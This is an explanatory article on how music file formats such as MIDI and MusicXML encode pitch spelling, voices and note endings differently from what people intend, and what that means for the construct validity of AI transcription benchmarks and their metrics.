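# Evaluating AI when data formats encode a different concept than people intend

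## What a file records and what people mean by it

Researchers mostly test AI systems with benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the usual benchmark as a dataset, "ground truth" labels that separate desired responses from undesired ones, and a metric that computes a score. The labels are stored in files, and each file's format defines what its fields hold. The people who designed the format often had another purpose in mind, such as driving a synthesiser or laying out a page. Fields usually have everyday names like *note* or *voice*, and people who build a test tend to read those names in their everyday sense, even though a field may hold something narrower.

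The *target concept* is what the people who set a test or a training reward want to know or get. The *encoded concept* is what the field in the file records, by its definition or by the way software fills it. These can differ. For example, MIDI, a format for passing notes between electronic instruments and computers, gives the black key just above middle C the number 61, whether a written score calls it C sharp (C♯) or D flat (D♭). Both sound the same on a piano, but a composer chooses between them and a music theorist treats them as different notes.

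### MIDI and MusicXML

MIDI, the Musical Instrument Digital Interface, is primarily a specification for connecting and controlling electronic instruments, as Lehrman explains in *What is MIDI?* (2017). A keyboard sends a note-on message when the player presses a key and a note-off message when the player releases it, which may not be when a listener hears the note stop. Both messages carry a key number and a velocity, according to the MIDI Association's *Summary of MIDI 1.0 Messages*, and pedals have separate control messages. Key numbers run from 0 to 127, with middle C at 60, and each step is a semitone, a twelfth of an octave. In standard tuning, key number n has a frequency of 440 × 2^((n − 69)/12) hertz, according to *Music notation*, a guide to the Python audio analysis library librosa, so key 61 is 277.18 Hz. MIDI has no symbol for a rest, so software infers silence from the absence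 of notes.

MusicXML is an open format for exchanging written scores between notation programs. More than 200 applications supported it by late 2017, according to W3C (2017), the web standards body that hosts the group in charge of it. MIDI records pitch as one number, while W3C's *The MIDI-Compatible Part of MusicXML* (2021) describes three fields for it in MusicXML, which are a step (the letter), an alteration (1 for sharp, −1 for flat) and an octave. In octave 4, C sharp is written as step C with alteration 1, and D flat as step D with alteration −1. A program that plays the file turns both into MIDI note 61.

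A MusicXML file mixes logical information (which note, in which bar) with visual information about the page and performance information about the sound. The MusicXML design notes explain that elements hold the logical information and attributes hold most of the rest, but that these boundaries are less clear in practice than in theory. For instance, a file records the length of a whole note both as a sounding duration and as a printed note type, and in jazz the two can differ. Notes can also have a voice number, whose meaning is a separate question. W3C requires only the elements needed to produce sound, so two valid files of the same piece can differ considerably in how much notation they contain.

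In *Data structures for music encoding*, Stutter (2024) argues that the design of an encoding system creates its own music theory. The encoder has to leave out anything the system's categories do not cover, or convert it into something they do. On this view, the theory built into MIDI treats music as keys being pressed and released.

### What the number 61 leaves open

Choosing the written name for a pitch is called pitch spelling. According to *Pitch Spelling Jazz Lead Sheets, Solo Transcriptions, Classical Piano and Monophonic Scores* (Bouquillard and Jacquemard, 2026), a good spelling limits the number of sharp and flat signs on the page, and the remaining signs show a reader a note's function in its key and where the music changes key. Spelling also helps with harmonic analysis and with matching melodic patterns, according to *PKSpell* (2021), which presents a neural network for the task.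 But most digital music is audio or MIDI, and neither records spelling.

Some test questions survive the loss and others do not:

| Question about the note | Answer from a MIDI file | Answer from a written score |
|---|---|---|
| Which piano key is it? | 61 | 61, by conversion |
| What is its frequency in standard tuning? | 277.18 Hz | 277.18 Hz, by conversion |
| How many semitones is it above middle C? | 1 | 1 |
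| What is its written name? | No answer | C♯ or D♭, as printed |
| What interval does it form with middle C? | No answer beyond "one semitone" | Augmented unison for C♯, minor second for D♭ |

AI benchmarks include both kinds of question. *CMI-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models follow instructions about music, defines pitches as MIDI numbers in its prompt and requires one number as the answer, so the question matches the stored answer. *PitchBench* (2026) has questions about a single recorded note that require the answer as a MIDI number, a frequency, a note name, or a sung syllable with its accidental. The sample answers for syllables include both *do♯* and *re♭*. Both names are right for a lone note with no key around it, so a fair scorer would have to accept either, though only one might be right if the note were part of a melody.

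Software can guess a missing note name from the surrounding notes. When the developers of MusicXML moved a Schumann song through MIDI into two notation programs, Sibelius chose correctly between D sharp and E flat for key 63, but Finale did not. Bouquillard and Jacquemard ran a larger trial on 200 jazz lead sheets, which are one-line melodies with chord symbols. When they converted the scores to MIDI and back with the notation program MuseScore, only 64.38% of the note names matched the originals, even though the MIDI files still held the key signature. The PKSpell algorithm reached 96.71%, and their own algorithm reached 98.01% when it could also use the chord symbols. Context therefore recovers most of the note names that MIDI drops, but the best result still gets roughly 400 of some 21,000 notes wrong.

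A guess of this kind can enter a dataset without anyone noticing. The librosa function that converts pitch numbers to note names assumes C major unless the user supplies a key, so 61 becomes C♯, but it becomes D♭ if the user specifies F major. *SheetSage2* (2026), a system that transcribes music into lead sheets, uses a fixed table for each key. In C major, its table writes melody key 80 as G♯, an augmented fifth above C, though a composer might well have wanted A♭, a minor sixth. These defaults are sensible for a program that has to output some name, but they would be poor reference answers for a test of spelling, because a system would be scored on whether it matched the defaults.

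### From target concept to score

People make several decisions between working out what they want to know and publishing a number. They choose a format and use it to store a *reference*, the answer they will compare with a system's output. They also choose a *metric*, the rule that turns the output and the reference into a score. If developers then train a system to raise that score, the score becomes a *reward*. The encoded concept can replace the target at any of these steps.

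Suppose a music publisher wants a system that writes down melodies as a trained copyist would, with the correct note names. If the publisher's engineers store the melodies as MIDI, they lose those names, because MIDI gives D flat and C sharp the same key number. MusicXML can store the names, but the engineers might create the files by converting MIDI with a library's default key. The reference would then contain valid note names that reflect only that default. Even if the reference keeps the composer's spelling, the metric might convert both the reference and the system's output to key numbers before comparing them. If the engineers then call the score "transcription accuracy", readers will take it to cover whatever they understand by transcription. If they use a score based on key numbers as a training reward, the system gets no reward for learning to spell notes correctly.

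The metric can also measure things that have little to do with music. In one CMI-Bench item the stored answer was 49, and a model replied in a sentence that put the frequency at around 135 Hz. CMI-Bench notes that 135 Hz corresponds to key 49, but the reply ignored the required format. A rule that accepts only a bare integer gives that reply no credit, so the score depends on both recognizing the pitch and following the format.

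The choice of comparison can move a score a long way. Take a melody of 10 notes. A system outputs 8 notes, and 6 of them agree with the reference in time and key number. *Precision*, the share of the output that is right, is 6/8, or 0.75. *Recall*, the share of the reference that the system found, is 6/10, or 0.60. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

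The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system cannot get a high F1 by writing down many extra notes or only the one note it is sure of. Now suppose that two of the six matching notes are D flats in the score and that the system wrote C sharp. A metric that compares note names finds only 4 matches. Precision falls to 0.50, recall to 0.40 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.44, although the system's output is the same. The higher F1 is the relevant one for a person who wants to play the melody on a synthesiser, while the publisher needs the lower one.

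### Construct validity

A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the concept it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) brings a related four-level scheme to AI, adapted from Adcock and Collier's work on measurement in political science. The *background concept* is all the meanings that people attach to a term such as "recognising a note". The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, for example "gives the letter, accidental and octave printed in the score". The *instrument* is whatever produces the scores, here the reference files and the matching rule. The *measurements* are the scores themselves.

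Wallach and colleagues want to debate whether the definition is the right one separately from whether the instrument carries it out. A composer can join the debate about definitions without reading any code. Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers often appear to jump from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves it unclear what the researchers have measured. A ready-made file format makes that jump very easy because it already contains a definition that someone else wrote. Wallach and colleagues also point out that common use of a set of labels is not evidence that anyone has validated them.

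*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark authors handle this. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 conference papers to 2,189, which a language model then screened (with an F1 of 84% against human labels on a sample of 50). From these, 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Of the 445, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. The most common metric was exact matching against a stored answer, which 81.3% used at least in part. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also excluded benchmarks that need audio, so it has no direct evidence on music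 or speech.

A benchmark can behave differently from how its creators describe it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank the models in much the same order, and benchmarks for different concepts should agree less. The team dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. Four no longer separated the models. The other four compared free-text answers with a label by exact match, and their rankings correlated poorly with those of an earlier large study (0.25, against 0.74 for the ten other benchmarks the studies shared). The team attributed this to how the models formatted their answers.

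Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, safety benchmarks with the same stated concept often ranked the models differently, while reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were hard to tell apart by their rankings. In a joint regression, a shared answer format (multiple choice, text matched to a label, or text graded by another model) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. The accuracy score of BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. One BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right choice is "not answerable", and a model can miss it through prejudice or bad reasoning.

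Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between safety tests may mean that a word like "bias" covers several different things, and that general ability may raise all the capability scores at once. Some benchmarks did behave as their designers intended. For example, tests of over-refusal (declining harmless requests) came out clearly separate from tests of refusing harmful ones. Rankings can show that a benchmark's results resemble those of unexpected benchmarks, but someone has to read the items in the file to find out why, as the team did with BBQ.

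### Wrong labels and noise

A file can record a different concept than people intend even when the data contains no errors. If a MIDI file has 62 where the pianist pressed 61, the file is wrong by MIDI's definition, and anyone with a good recording can correct it. Bouquillard and Jacquemard made similar corrections where a digital edition of Charlie Parker's solos differed from the printed book in a few spellings. Random noise consists of scattered mistakes, such as when a tired annotator enters C sharp for D flat in one bar and the reverse in another. Adding two more annotators and taking the majority answer will correct most of these.

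A 61 that stands for a D flat is a correct entry, and every careful annotator would enter the same number. Proofreading therefore can't close the gap between what the file records and what people mean by it, and ten thousand more files would have the same gap.

The same problem occurs in MusicXML, even though the format can store note names. In the digital Parker edition, every solo has a key signature without sharps or flats, although the music is often not in C major, and the notes B♯, C♭, E♯ and F♭ never occur. Bouquillard and Jacquemard read these as editorial choices. A test that treated the key signature field as the key of the piece would mark a system wrong for identifying the key correctly. When Bouquillard and Jacquemard barred their own algorithm from using the spellings absent from the edition, its agreement with the files rose from 96.92% to 98.04% in one setting. This increase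 came from matching the editors' choices more closely, not from analyzing Parker's harmony better.

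## Voices in a score file and voices that people hear

In a MusicXML file, a note can have a voice number as well as a pitch and duration. A choir singer, a psychologist who studies hearing and a programmer who writes notation software would each expect that number to mean something different. Researchers use it to train and evaluate systems that turn recordings, MIDI files and scanned pages into readable scores, so what the number encodes determines what those systems learn.

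### Lines, streams and layers

To a choir singer, a voice is a line of notes that don't overlap, such as the alto part of a hymn. Instrumental music has voices too. A four-part fugue has four of them, even when one pianist plays them all.

Listeners do not always hear the lines separately. *Voice and Stream* (Cambouropoulos, 2008) instead treats a voice as an *auditory stream*, a series of sounds that a listener hears as belonging together. Such a voice can contain several notes at once if the listener hears them as a single sound. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration/Segregation in Auditory Streaming* (Karydis, Nanopoulos and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the difference with three versions of a short chord progression, written with one, two and three simultaneous lines. A singer would count one, two and three voices, but a listener hears a single stream of accompaniment each time. Conversely,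 one line that leaps between high and low notes can sound like two streams.

In notation programs, a voice is a layer of notes on a staff. When notes overlap without starting and ending together, the program needs separate layers so that it can point the stems up in one and down in the other, join each layer's short notes with beams, and fill its gaps with rests. A layer can contain chords, as a stream can, but editors choose layers to make the page legible, and these may or may not match what people hear. Karydis and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm by Kilian and Hoos that can divide a four-part fugue into two "voices", which is convenient for filling two staves but doesn't match anything a listener would pick out.

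### How programs fill the field

W3C's *The &lt;voice&gt; element* (2021) defines a voice as a series of musical events, such as notes, chords and rests, that "proceeds linearly in time". The field accepts any text. The definition has no rule for deciding which notes share a voice, and it doesn't require voice 1 in one bar to continue voice 1 from the bar before. The mention of chords and rests suggests a layer more than a choral part, but a careful person could use the field for any of the three notions.

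Software developers had to fit their own structures into MusicXML's single voice field. Recordare, the company that created the format, explains in *MusicXML Translation Issues* that the notation program Finale divides each bar of a staff into as many as four layers, each of which can hold one or two voices. Recordare describes both layers and voices as "similar to" the MusicXML field.

Users run into the differences when they move files between programs. In the MuseScore bug report *Entered voices don't match outputted voices don't match in musicxml file*, a user had spent a long time marking the voices in Bach's Goldberg Variations to analyse them with other software. A small test score with voices labelled 1 to 4 had voices numbered 5, 7 and 8 after export. People replied that MuseScore numbers voices from 1 to 4 on each staff, while MusicXML distinguishes them across the whole instrument,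 so MuseScore always exports the second staff's voices as 5 to 8. MuseScore also requires a first voice on every staff, which accounts for the 5. The user wanted to follow soprano, alto, tenor and bass as they moved between staves, and then realised that MuseScore had no way to record this.

Another user complained to the MusicXML community, in a discussion titled *Voice standardization*, that three programs for piano scores all assigned voices differently. One person replied that every application has to map MusicXML's concept of a voice onto its own. Another recalled that when the format was created, people saw having several possible encodings of a score as more of a feature than a problem, and thought that machine learning had since pushed opinion towards one correct encoding per score.

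### Notes as a graph

In *Cluster and Separate*, Foscarin, Karystinaios and colleagues (2024) built a system to identify voices in the sense of layers, and stated that this was the sense they meant. Its input is piano music with exact pitches and rhythms but no layout, such as a MIDI file in which software has already aligned the notes to a rhythmic grid. The system assigns each note to one of the two staves and to a voice. Voices may contain chords and may cross between staves.

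The system represents the piece as a graph with one point per note. Lines between the points show four relations in time: two notes start together, or one starts while the other is sounding, as the other ends, or after a silence. Each point also has the note's pitch class (its position among the twelve semitones), its octave and its length relative to the bar. A neural network with about three million parameters passes information along these lines, so its description of each note reflects the notes around it.

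The network uses those descriptions to predict the staff and two new kinds of link. A *chord edge* joins notes that start and end together and belong to the same voice. A *voice edge* runs from a note to the next one in its voice, even if rests come between them. When one chord follows another in the same voice, every note of the first has a voice edge to every note of the second.

Raw predictions can contradict each other, for instance by merging two voices into one halfway through a bar. The program therefore combines each predicted chord into a single point, selects the most probable set of links in which each point has at most one predecessor and one successor, and then splits the chords back into notes.

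Earlier neural systems predicted a voice number for each note, so their developers had to fix a maximum number. High voice numbers are also so rare that a network has few examples to learn from. Predicting links avoids both problems. Links keep only the grouping from the encoded concept, so voices 5 and 6 produce the same links as voices 1 and 2, and the MuseScore user's complaint about numbering no longer applies.

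### Weighting the links

The reference links come from the voice numbers stored in finished scores. Simply counting matching links would let thick chords dominate the result, since two successive four-note chords have 16 links between them and two successive single notes have one. Foscarin and colleagues therefore use a weighted F1 from *Joint Estimation of Note Values and Voices for Audio-to-Score Piano Transcription* (Hiramatsu, Nakamura and Yoshii, 2021).

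Let a(i,j) be 1 if the reference has a voice edge from note i to a later note j, and 0 if it does not. Let â(i,j) be the same for the system's output. Let w(i) be the number of notes in the chord that contains note i in the reference, counting i itself, and ŵ(i) the number in the system's output. Then

precision = Σ [a(i,j) × â(i,j) / ŵ(i)] / Σ [â(i,j) / ŵ(i)]

recall = Σ [a(i,j) × â(i,j) / w(i)] / Σ [a(i,j) / w(i)]

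and F1 is their harmonic mean, as before. For two four-note chords the division brings the total weight down from 16 to 4. The correction is only partial, because it uses the size of the first chord and ignores the second. A step from a single note to a four-note chord still has a weight of 4, while the step back from the chord to a single note has a weight of 1.

Hiramatsu and colleagues added up these terms over a whole piece. Foscarin and colleagues count only pairs of notes within the same bar, for two reasons. First, the only printed sign that notes in different bars share a voice is a beam drawn across a barline, and none of their scores contains one. Second, engraving software lets the voice number change from bar to bar, and in many digitised scores a motive that belongs to one voice gets a different number when it returns in another bar. Foscarin and colleagues call such cross-bar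 labels "often wrongly annotated". The labels are wrong if "voice" means a musical line, but they are correct as layer numbers, because each bar prints as its editor intended.

### A melody that changes number at the barline

Suppose someone types in an unaccompanied melody of eight notes, four in each of two bars, using voice 1 for the first bar and voice 2 for the second. The file then has three voice edges in each bar and none across the barline.

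A system that follows the melody finds all six, and adds a seventh from the fourth note to the fifth. There are no chords, so every weight is 1. If the metric counts links across bars,

precision = 6/7 ≈ 0.86, recall = 6/6 = 1, F1 = 2 × (6/7) × 1 / (6/7 + 1) = 12/13 ≈ 0.92

The system made no musical error. Another system that broke the melody at the barline, just as the typist did, would get a perfect F1 of 1. If developers used this F1 as a reward, they would train the system to reproduce the break.

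Under the same-bar rule, the seventh link is not counted and both systems get 1. This removes an undeserved penalty, but the result no longer distinguishes the two systems. The share of links the rule ignores depends on the music. A sixteen-bar melody with four notes in each bar has 63 links between consecutive notes, and 15 of them, nearly a quarter, cross a barline. A slow melody with one note per bar has no links within a bar, so a system could connect its notes in any way without affecting the evaluation score.

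### Results on pop and Romantic piano music

Foscarin and colleagues trained one model on two collections and tested it on scores held back from each. The J-Pop set consists mostly of simple melodies over chords. The DCML Romantic Corpus contains harder piano music, with many voices and lines that cross between the staves.

They compared the model with two other methods. The first, their own baseline, puts every note below middle C on the lower staff, groups simultaneous notes on a staff into chords, and links notes that are close in time and pitch. The second, by Shibata and colleagues, separates the two hands and then applies musical rules of thumb within each. On the pop set, the voice F1 was 85.4 for the baseline, 92.2 for Shibata and colleagues' method, and 96.6 for the new model. On the Romantic set, the scores were 78.2, 84.9, and 89.9, respectively.

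The Romantic scores also allowed a breakdown by the number of voices in each bar:

| Voices in the bar | Bars | Foscarin and colleagues | Shibata and colleagues, one voice per staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 322 | 96.6 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 4,576 | 94.1 | 89.3 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| 4 | 719 | 81.6 | 80.5 |
| 5 | 99 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| 6 | 17 | 78.4 | 68.9 |

Scores fall as the number of voices rises, although 17 bars are too few to say much about six voices. On four-voice bars, the method of Shibata and colleagues scored 80.5 when limited to one voice per staff, about one point below a system with no such limit. With that limit, the method can output at most two voices, so it cannot lay out a four-voice bar correctly. It scored lower, 75.1, when allowed two voices per staff. The metric gives credit for each correct link, and a system can get most links right while getting the number of voices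 wrong. An F1 of 80 therefore does not mean that four bars in five would print correctly.

### One reference per file

Foscarin and colleagues accept that, in general, separating voices with chords has several valid answers and that experts may disagree about them. They argue that restricting the task to engraving avoids this ambiguity, because they can then extract a "(unique)" reference directly from the digitised score.

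They are right about any given file, because it records which notes an editor put in the same layer in each bar, and nobody has to recruit annotators to find out. Using these recorded layers gave the team 1,204 scores to work with. It also suits their intended users, who want to print playable music from a MIDI file, and everyone else can tell from the task's name what to expect.

But the uniqueness is a property of the file, not of the piece. Two editors could lay out the same bar differently and both produce a legible page, and a system that matched one edition perfectly would score lower against the other. Foscarin and colleagues show a possible case in the third bar of Debussy's *Pagodes*, where their model grouped simultaneous notes into one chord and the original score divides them between the staves. A pianist would press the same keys at the same moments in either version. Pianists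 would have to judge whether the model's version is harder to read, because agreement with one edition can't settle that.

The two collections may not share a convention. Foscarin and colleagues warn that the rules for handling voices "may be fundamentally different" in pop and classical scores, and they leave the model to handle the difference. A model may then get part of a high evaluation score by recognising the style of a piece and imitating the habits of the people who entered that kind of music.

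Using engraved scores as input gives the system information about voices that it would have to infer in real use. In Schumann's *Kinderszenen*, two voices often meet on the same key at the same time. The score file stores two notes, where a system transcribing piano audio would normally report one, and the duplicate indicates that a second voice is present. Foscarin and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that a future version should take the single note and assign it to several voices.

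The restriction is still defensible because it replaces a question on which experts may disagree with one that can be answered from the file, and a publisher may care only about that answer. But the person colouring the lines of the Goldberg Variations needed an answer to the original question, and a voice F1 of 97 would not show whether the software could follow Bach's bass line from one bar to the next.

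### Labelling voices by ear

Gray and Bunescu (2020), in *From Note-Level to Chord-Level Neural Network Models for Voice Separation*, addressed how people hear voices, which the engraving task leaves out. They wanted software that could check whether music obeys traditional voice-leading rules, which govern how each part moves from chord to chord. Those rules apply to lines of single notes, so Gray and Bunescu kept the singer's notion of a voice. Any piece can be divided into such lines in many ways. They chose among these divisions based on how people hear music, requiring the lines to be as distinct from each other and as coherent within themselves as the music allowed.

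The annotators coloured the voices by hand in piano versions of 20 popular pieces, a total of 16,798 notes. They marked the most prominent lines first, usually the top and the bass. When louder lines masked the inner ones, they muted the lines already marked and listened to the rest. If an inner passage still allowed several readings, they chose the voices that were easiest to pick out in the full texture. The labels therefore reflect perception, but some record what a trained person can hear after repeated listening with parts removed, which is more than an audience hears in one performance.

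The annotation differs from the stored voice numbers in ways that renumbering could not fix. A note can belong to two voices at once, when two lines merge into it or one line splits. Of 17,096 pairs of consecutive notes within a voice, 2,278 involved such a link, and MusicXML's voice field has no agreed way to express these links. The annotators also routinely continued voices across barlines, and in one song they resumed two voices after a 16-bar gap because the same melody returned.

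Even in Bach, the written parts can differ from the voices people hear. In one chorale, two parts cross. Gray and Bunescu found that listeners can follow the crossing if each part has its own tone colour, but that on a piano the parts seem to bounce off each other. For a separate test on 50 chorales, they used the original parts as the reference, changing only the places where parts meet on one note. A system would lose marks on that test for reporting the crossing as listeners hear it on a piano.

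Annotators who label voices by ear can disagree, a problem that Foscarin and colleagues had avoided. On a first version of the popular pieces, which did not allow voices to converge or divide, the two annotators agreed on 96.08% of the labels. They resolved most of their differences by refining the guidelines, but some remained because they attended to different things in the music. Gray and Bunescu therefore trained and tested on one annotator's labels at a time. The published experiments use only Gray's labels, so this reference is also unique, but it records how one person heard the music.

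Karydis and colleagues had found a less laborious method for a small test. They chose four piano pieces (two Bach fugues, a Chopin mazurka and a Joplin waltz) on which they assumed analysts would agree without reservation. In these pieces, the streams that listeners hear match the separate columns of kern, a text-based score format, so the columns could be used as a record of what listeners hear. Their algorithm assigned between 92% and 100% of the notes correctly. By their account, most rival algorithms would have split the Chopin and the Joplin into at least four voices, because they looked for lines of single notes where a listener hears two streams. Using the columns this way works only for pieces where they match the heard streams, and someone has to check that they do before using the file.

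### Later systems for engraving and score recognition

Karystinaios, Foscarin and Widmer (2025), in *EngravingGNN*, extended the 2024 system to note names, clefs, key signatures, stem directions and other parts of a printed score. They kept the same-bar links and the weighted F1, and voice F1 rose slightly, to 96.8 on the pop set and 90.6 on the Romantic set. They count voices among the notation symbols that "don't influence the music", which is plainly the layer notion. Later in the same introduction, they describe voice edges as organising notes into "independent streams", a term from hearing research, so people who work on the distinction can evidently confuse the two notions too.

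The added outputs allow a more direct check of the page. Editors use layers partly to decide which way stems point. The new system's stem directions matched the stored scores for 85.1% of notes in the pop set and 73.6% in the Romantic set. Accuracy and F1 are not on the same scale, but someone who saw only the voice F1 of 90.6 would probably not guess that more than a quarter of the Romantic notes had the wrong stem direction relative to the edition.

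Some evidence suggests that voice errors are more closely related to how a score looks than to how it sounds. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 combinations of programs that turn piano recordings into scores. The voice error rate from an existing set of metrics correlated at 0.94 with a measure of how closely the written symbols matched. An average of five note-related error rates from the same set correlated at only 0.38 with that measure, but at 0.79 with listeners' preferences. All 24 combinations used one of three programs for the final step from MIDI to score, so the 0.94 may largely reflect differences among those three.

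Systems that read scanned music have to recover the layers from the printed page. *From Image to Music Language* (Xu, Li and Hou, 2026) describes voice separation as usually the hardest part of rebuilding a score's structure from detected symbols. Notes from several voices can sit at almost the same horizontal position, a single voice can run across both staves, and editors often print one rest for two voices. The paper's system also works bar by bar. When it finishes one voice and has to begin another, the training labels accept any valid starting note, so the network does not learn an arbitrary order of voices.

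Some developers let users leave voices out. Martinez-Sevilla, Cerveto-Serrano and colleagues (*Sheet Music Benchmark*, 2025) improved a score comparison tool so it can match the notes in a bar "without regard to voicing". Xu and colleagues point out that a MIDI export doesn't need voice assignments either. Once the system has placed every note on the time axis, it can write a playable file.

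## When a piano note ends

A playable file doesn't need voice numbers, but it does need a start and an end for every note. The start of a piano note is easy to place, because the sound is loudest when the hammer hits the string. The end is harder to place, because the pianist can release the key at one time, the listener can stop hearing the note at another, and the length written in the score can run out at a third. Research on automatic transcription uses the word *offset* for more than one of these times.

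### The key, the string and the page

Pressing a piano key lifts a felt damper off the string and makes a hammer strike it. When the pianist releases the key, the damper falls back and stops the string. The sustain pedal lifts all the dampers at once, so while the pedal is down, a string keeps sounding after the pianist releases the key.

Suppose a pianist plays a quarter note at 120 beats per minute with the pedal down. The note's *written duration* is 0.5 seconds. The pianist's finger leaves the key after 0.3 seconds, which is the *key release*. The string keeps sounding until the pianist lifts the pedal 2.0 seconds after the note began and the damper silences it, which is the *sounding end*.

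A MIDI note-off message records when the key is released. If the file also has the pedal messages, software can use both to estimate when the sound ends. The score gives the written duration. All three are legitimate answers to "how long was that note?", but different people need them. A teacher checking a student's touch needs the key release, a producer recreating the sound needs the time the sound ends, and a copyist needs the written duration.

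Even the moment when a note stops sounding has no exact time. *Piano Transcription in the Studio Using an Extensible Alternating Directions Framework* (2016) points out that a string keeps vibrating briefly after the note's nominal end, which makes the true end uncertain in principle. When the pedal is held for a long time, a high note may also fade to nothing well before the damper comes down.

### Longer notes in the reference

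Onsets and Frames, a neural network from Google, became a standard baseline for piano transcription. One part detects when notes start, and another estimates which of the 88 keys are sounding in each 32-millisecond slice of the recording. In the paper of the same name, Hawthorne, Elsen and colleagues (2018) trained it on synthesised pieces from MAPS, a collection of piano audio with matching MIDI files. They tested it on MAPS recordings of a Disklavier, an acoustic piano that can record and replay MIDI.

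Before training and testing, they used the pedal messages to lengthen notes. If a note was active when the pedal went down, they extended it until the pedal came up or the pianist struck the same key again. The quarter note above would go from 0.3 seconds to 2.0. In both the training labels and the reference, "duration" now meant roughly the time until the damper returned to the string, rather than the time until the key was released. The notes were still expressed in MIDI's terms.

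Hawthorne and colleagues had good reasons to lengthen notes to account for the pedal. They wanted transcriptions with all the information that matters to a listener, and a recording made with the pedal down has little trace of when the fingers left the keys. The 2016 paper had already adjusted its reference notes for the pedal, and the lengthened notes matched the durations in text files that came with MAPS.

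Anyone with the key releases and pedal messages can compute the lengthened notes, but no one can reverse the calculation from the lengthened notes alone. If the pedal is held until 2.0 seconds, a note whose key is released at 0.3 seconds and one whose key is released at 1.9 seconds both end at 2.0.

Hawthorne and colleagues wanted to include the commercial program AnthemScore in their comparison, but it produces a MusicXML score with durations rounded to note values. They concluded that they couldn't accurately compare those durations with timings in milliseconds.

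*Multi-Task Multi-Frame Visual Piano Transcription* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports that later audio systems kept the pedal extension for both training and evaluation, and that the resulting note ends can fall several seconds after the MIDI note-off. One of the systems it lists, from *High-resolution Piano Transcription with Pedals by Regressing Onset and Offset Times* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2020), also transcribes the pedal, using a separately trained network. This adds useful information but doesn't recover the key releases that the lengthened notes have replaced. The system in *Streaming Piano Transcription Based on Consistent Onset and Offset Decoding* (2025) outputs the pedal's release together with the ends of the notes it was holding. The paper describes the pedal as affecting the "actual" durations, meaning how long the notes sound.

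### What counts as a correct note

Most researchers score transcriptions with mir_eval, an open-source Python library. Let a reference note have pitch p, start s and end e, and let the system's note have pitch p̂, start ŝ and end ê, with times in seconds. The two match if

p̂ = p

|ŝ − s| ≤ 0.05

|ê − e| ≤ max(0.05, 0.2 × (e − s))

The note's start must be within 50 milliseconds of the reference start, and its end must be within 50 milliseconds or 20% of the reference duration, whichever is greater, of the reference end. Each reference note can match only one note in the output. *Onset-only F1* ignores the condition on the end, while *note-with-offset F1* requires all three conditions. A stricter version also checks velocity, which reflects how hard the pianist struck the key. *Frame F1* instead divides time into short slices and compares which pitches are active in each.

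The rules are still in use. *MuScriptor* (2026), which presents an open multi-instrument transcription model, uses onset-only and note-with-offset F1, and describes the latter as rewarding models that capture "note-off events and sustain". When a piano's sustain pedal is down, however, a note keeps sounding after its note-off event. For drum hits, the paper scores only the onset.

Three systems could all get the quarter note's pitch and start right but give different ends for it: the key release, the end of its written duration, and the moment the sound stops.

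| Reference | Accepted ends | Answer 0.3 s | Answer 0.5 s | Answer 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key release, 0.3 s | 0.24 to 0.36 s | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Written duration, 0.5 s | 0.40 to 0.60 s | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Sounding end, 2.0 s | 1.60 to 2.40 s | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

Each answer fails against the other two references because the differences between them are far larger than the tolerance. Suppose a piece has 100 notes, the pedal prolongs 60 of them beyond the tolerance, and a system finds every key press and key release exactly. Its onset-only F1 is 1. Against lengthened reference notes, only 40 notes match, so precision, recall and note-with-offset F1 are all 0.40, even though the system made no mistake under MIDI's definition.

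Lengthening the notes also makes the test more lenient about when they end. The allowed error for the quarter note is 0.06 seconds around the key release but 0.4 seconds around the end of the sound.

### Whether the scores match what people hear

Hawthorne and colleagues argued that a high note-with-offset F1 would correspond to a transcription that sounds good, because it measures both when notes start and how long they last. A file with only starts would have to be played staccato, or a program would have to guess when to release each note. They had some evidence from their own system. When they stopped using the detected starts to filter the final notes, frame F1 rose slightly, but note-with-offset F1 fell by 31% in relative terms. They thought the result sounded significantly worse, so note-with-offset F1 matched what they heard better than frame F1 did.

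In *Investigating the Perceptual Validity of Evaluation Metrics for Automatic Piano Music Transcription*, Ycart, Liu and colleagues (2020) put the question to a larger group, collecting 4,501 judgements from 186 people in an online test. For each judgement, participants heard a five-to-ten-second reference excerpt and two transcriptions of it, all played with the same sampled piano sound. They chose the transcription that sounded more like the reference and rated how difficult the choice was.

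The transcriptions came from four systems that the team chose for their different methods. Onsets and Frames was the most recent. The other three were a system that breaks a recording down into the sound patterns of single notes, a simpler neural network that processes the recording slice by slice, and a system built on hand-designed features.

| System | Onset-only F1 | Note-with-offset F1 | Frame F1 |
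|---|---|---|---|
| Onsets and Frames | 84.9 | 66.2 | 83.8 |
| Note patterns | 65.7 | 30.0 | 66.4 |
| Simple neural network | 63.2 | 28.0 | 66.1 |
| Hand-designed features | 38.3 | 13.2 | 62.7 |

The listeners ranked the four systems in the same order as all three metrics did. This supports using the standard scores to choose among these systems, even though the scores weight all errors equally and do not account for melody, harmony or rhythm. The scores also take little effort to compute, and two laboratories can get the same number from the same files.
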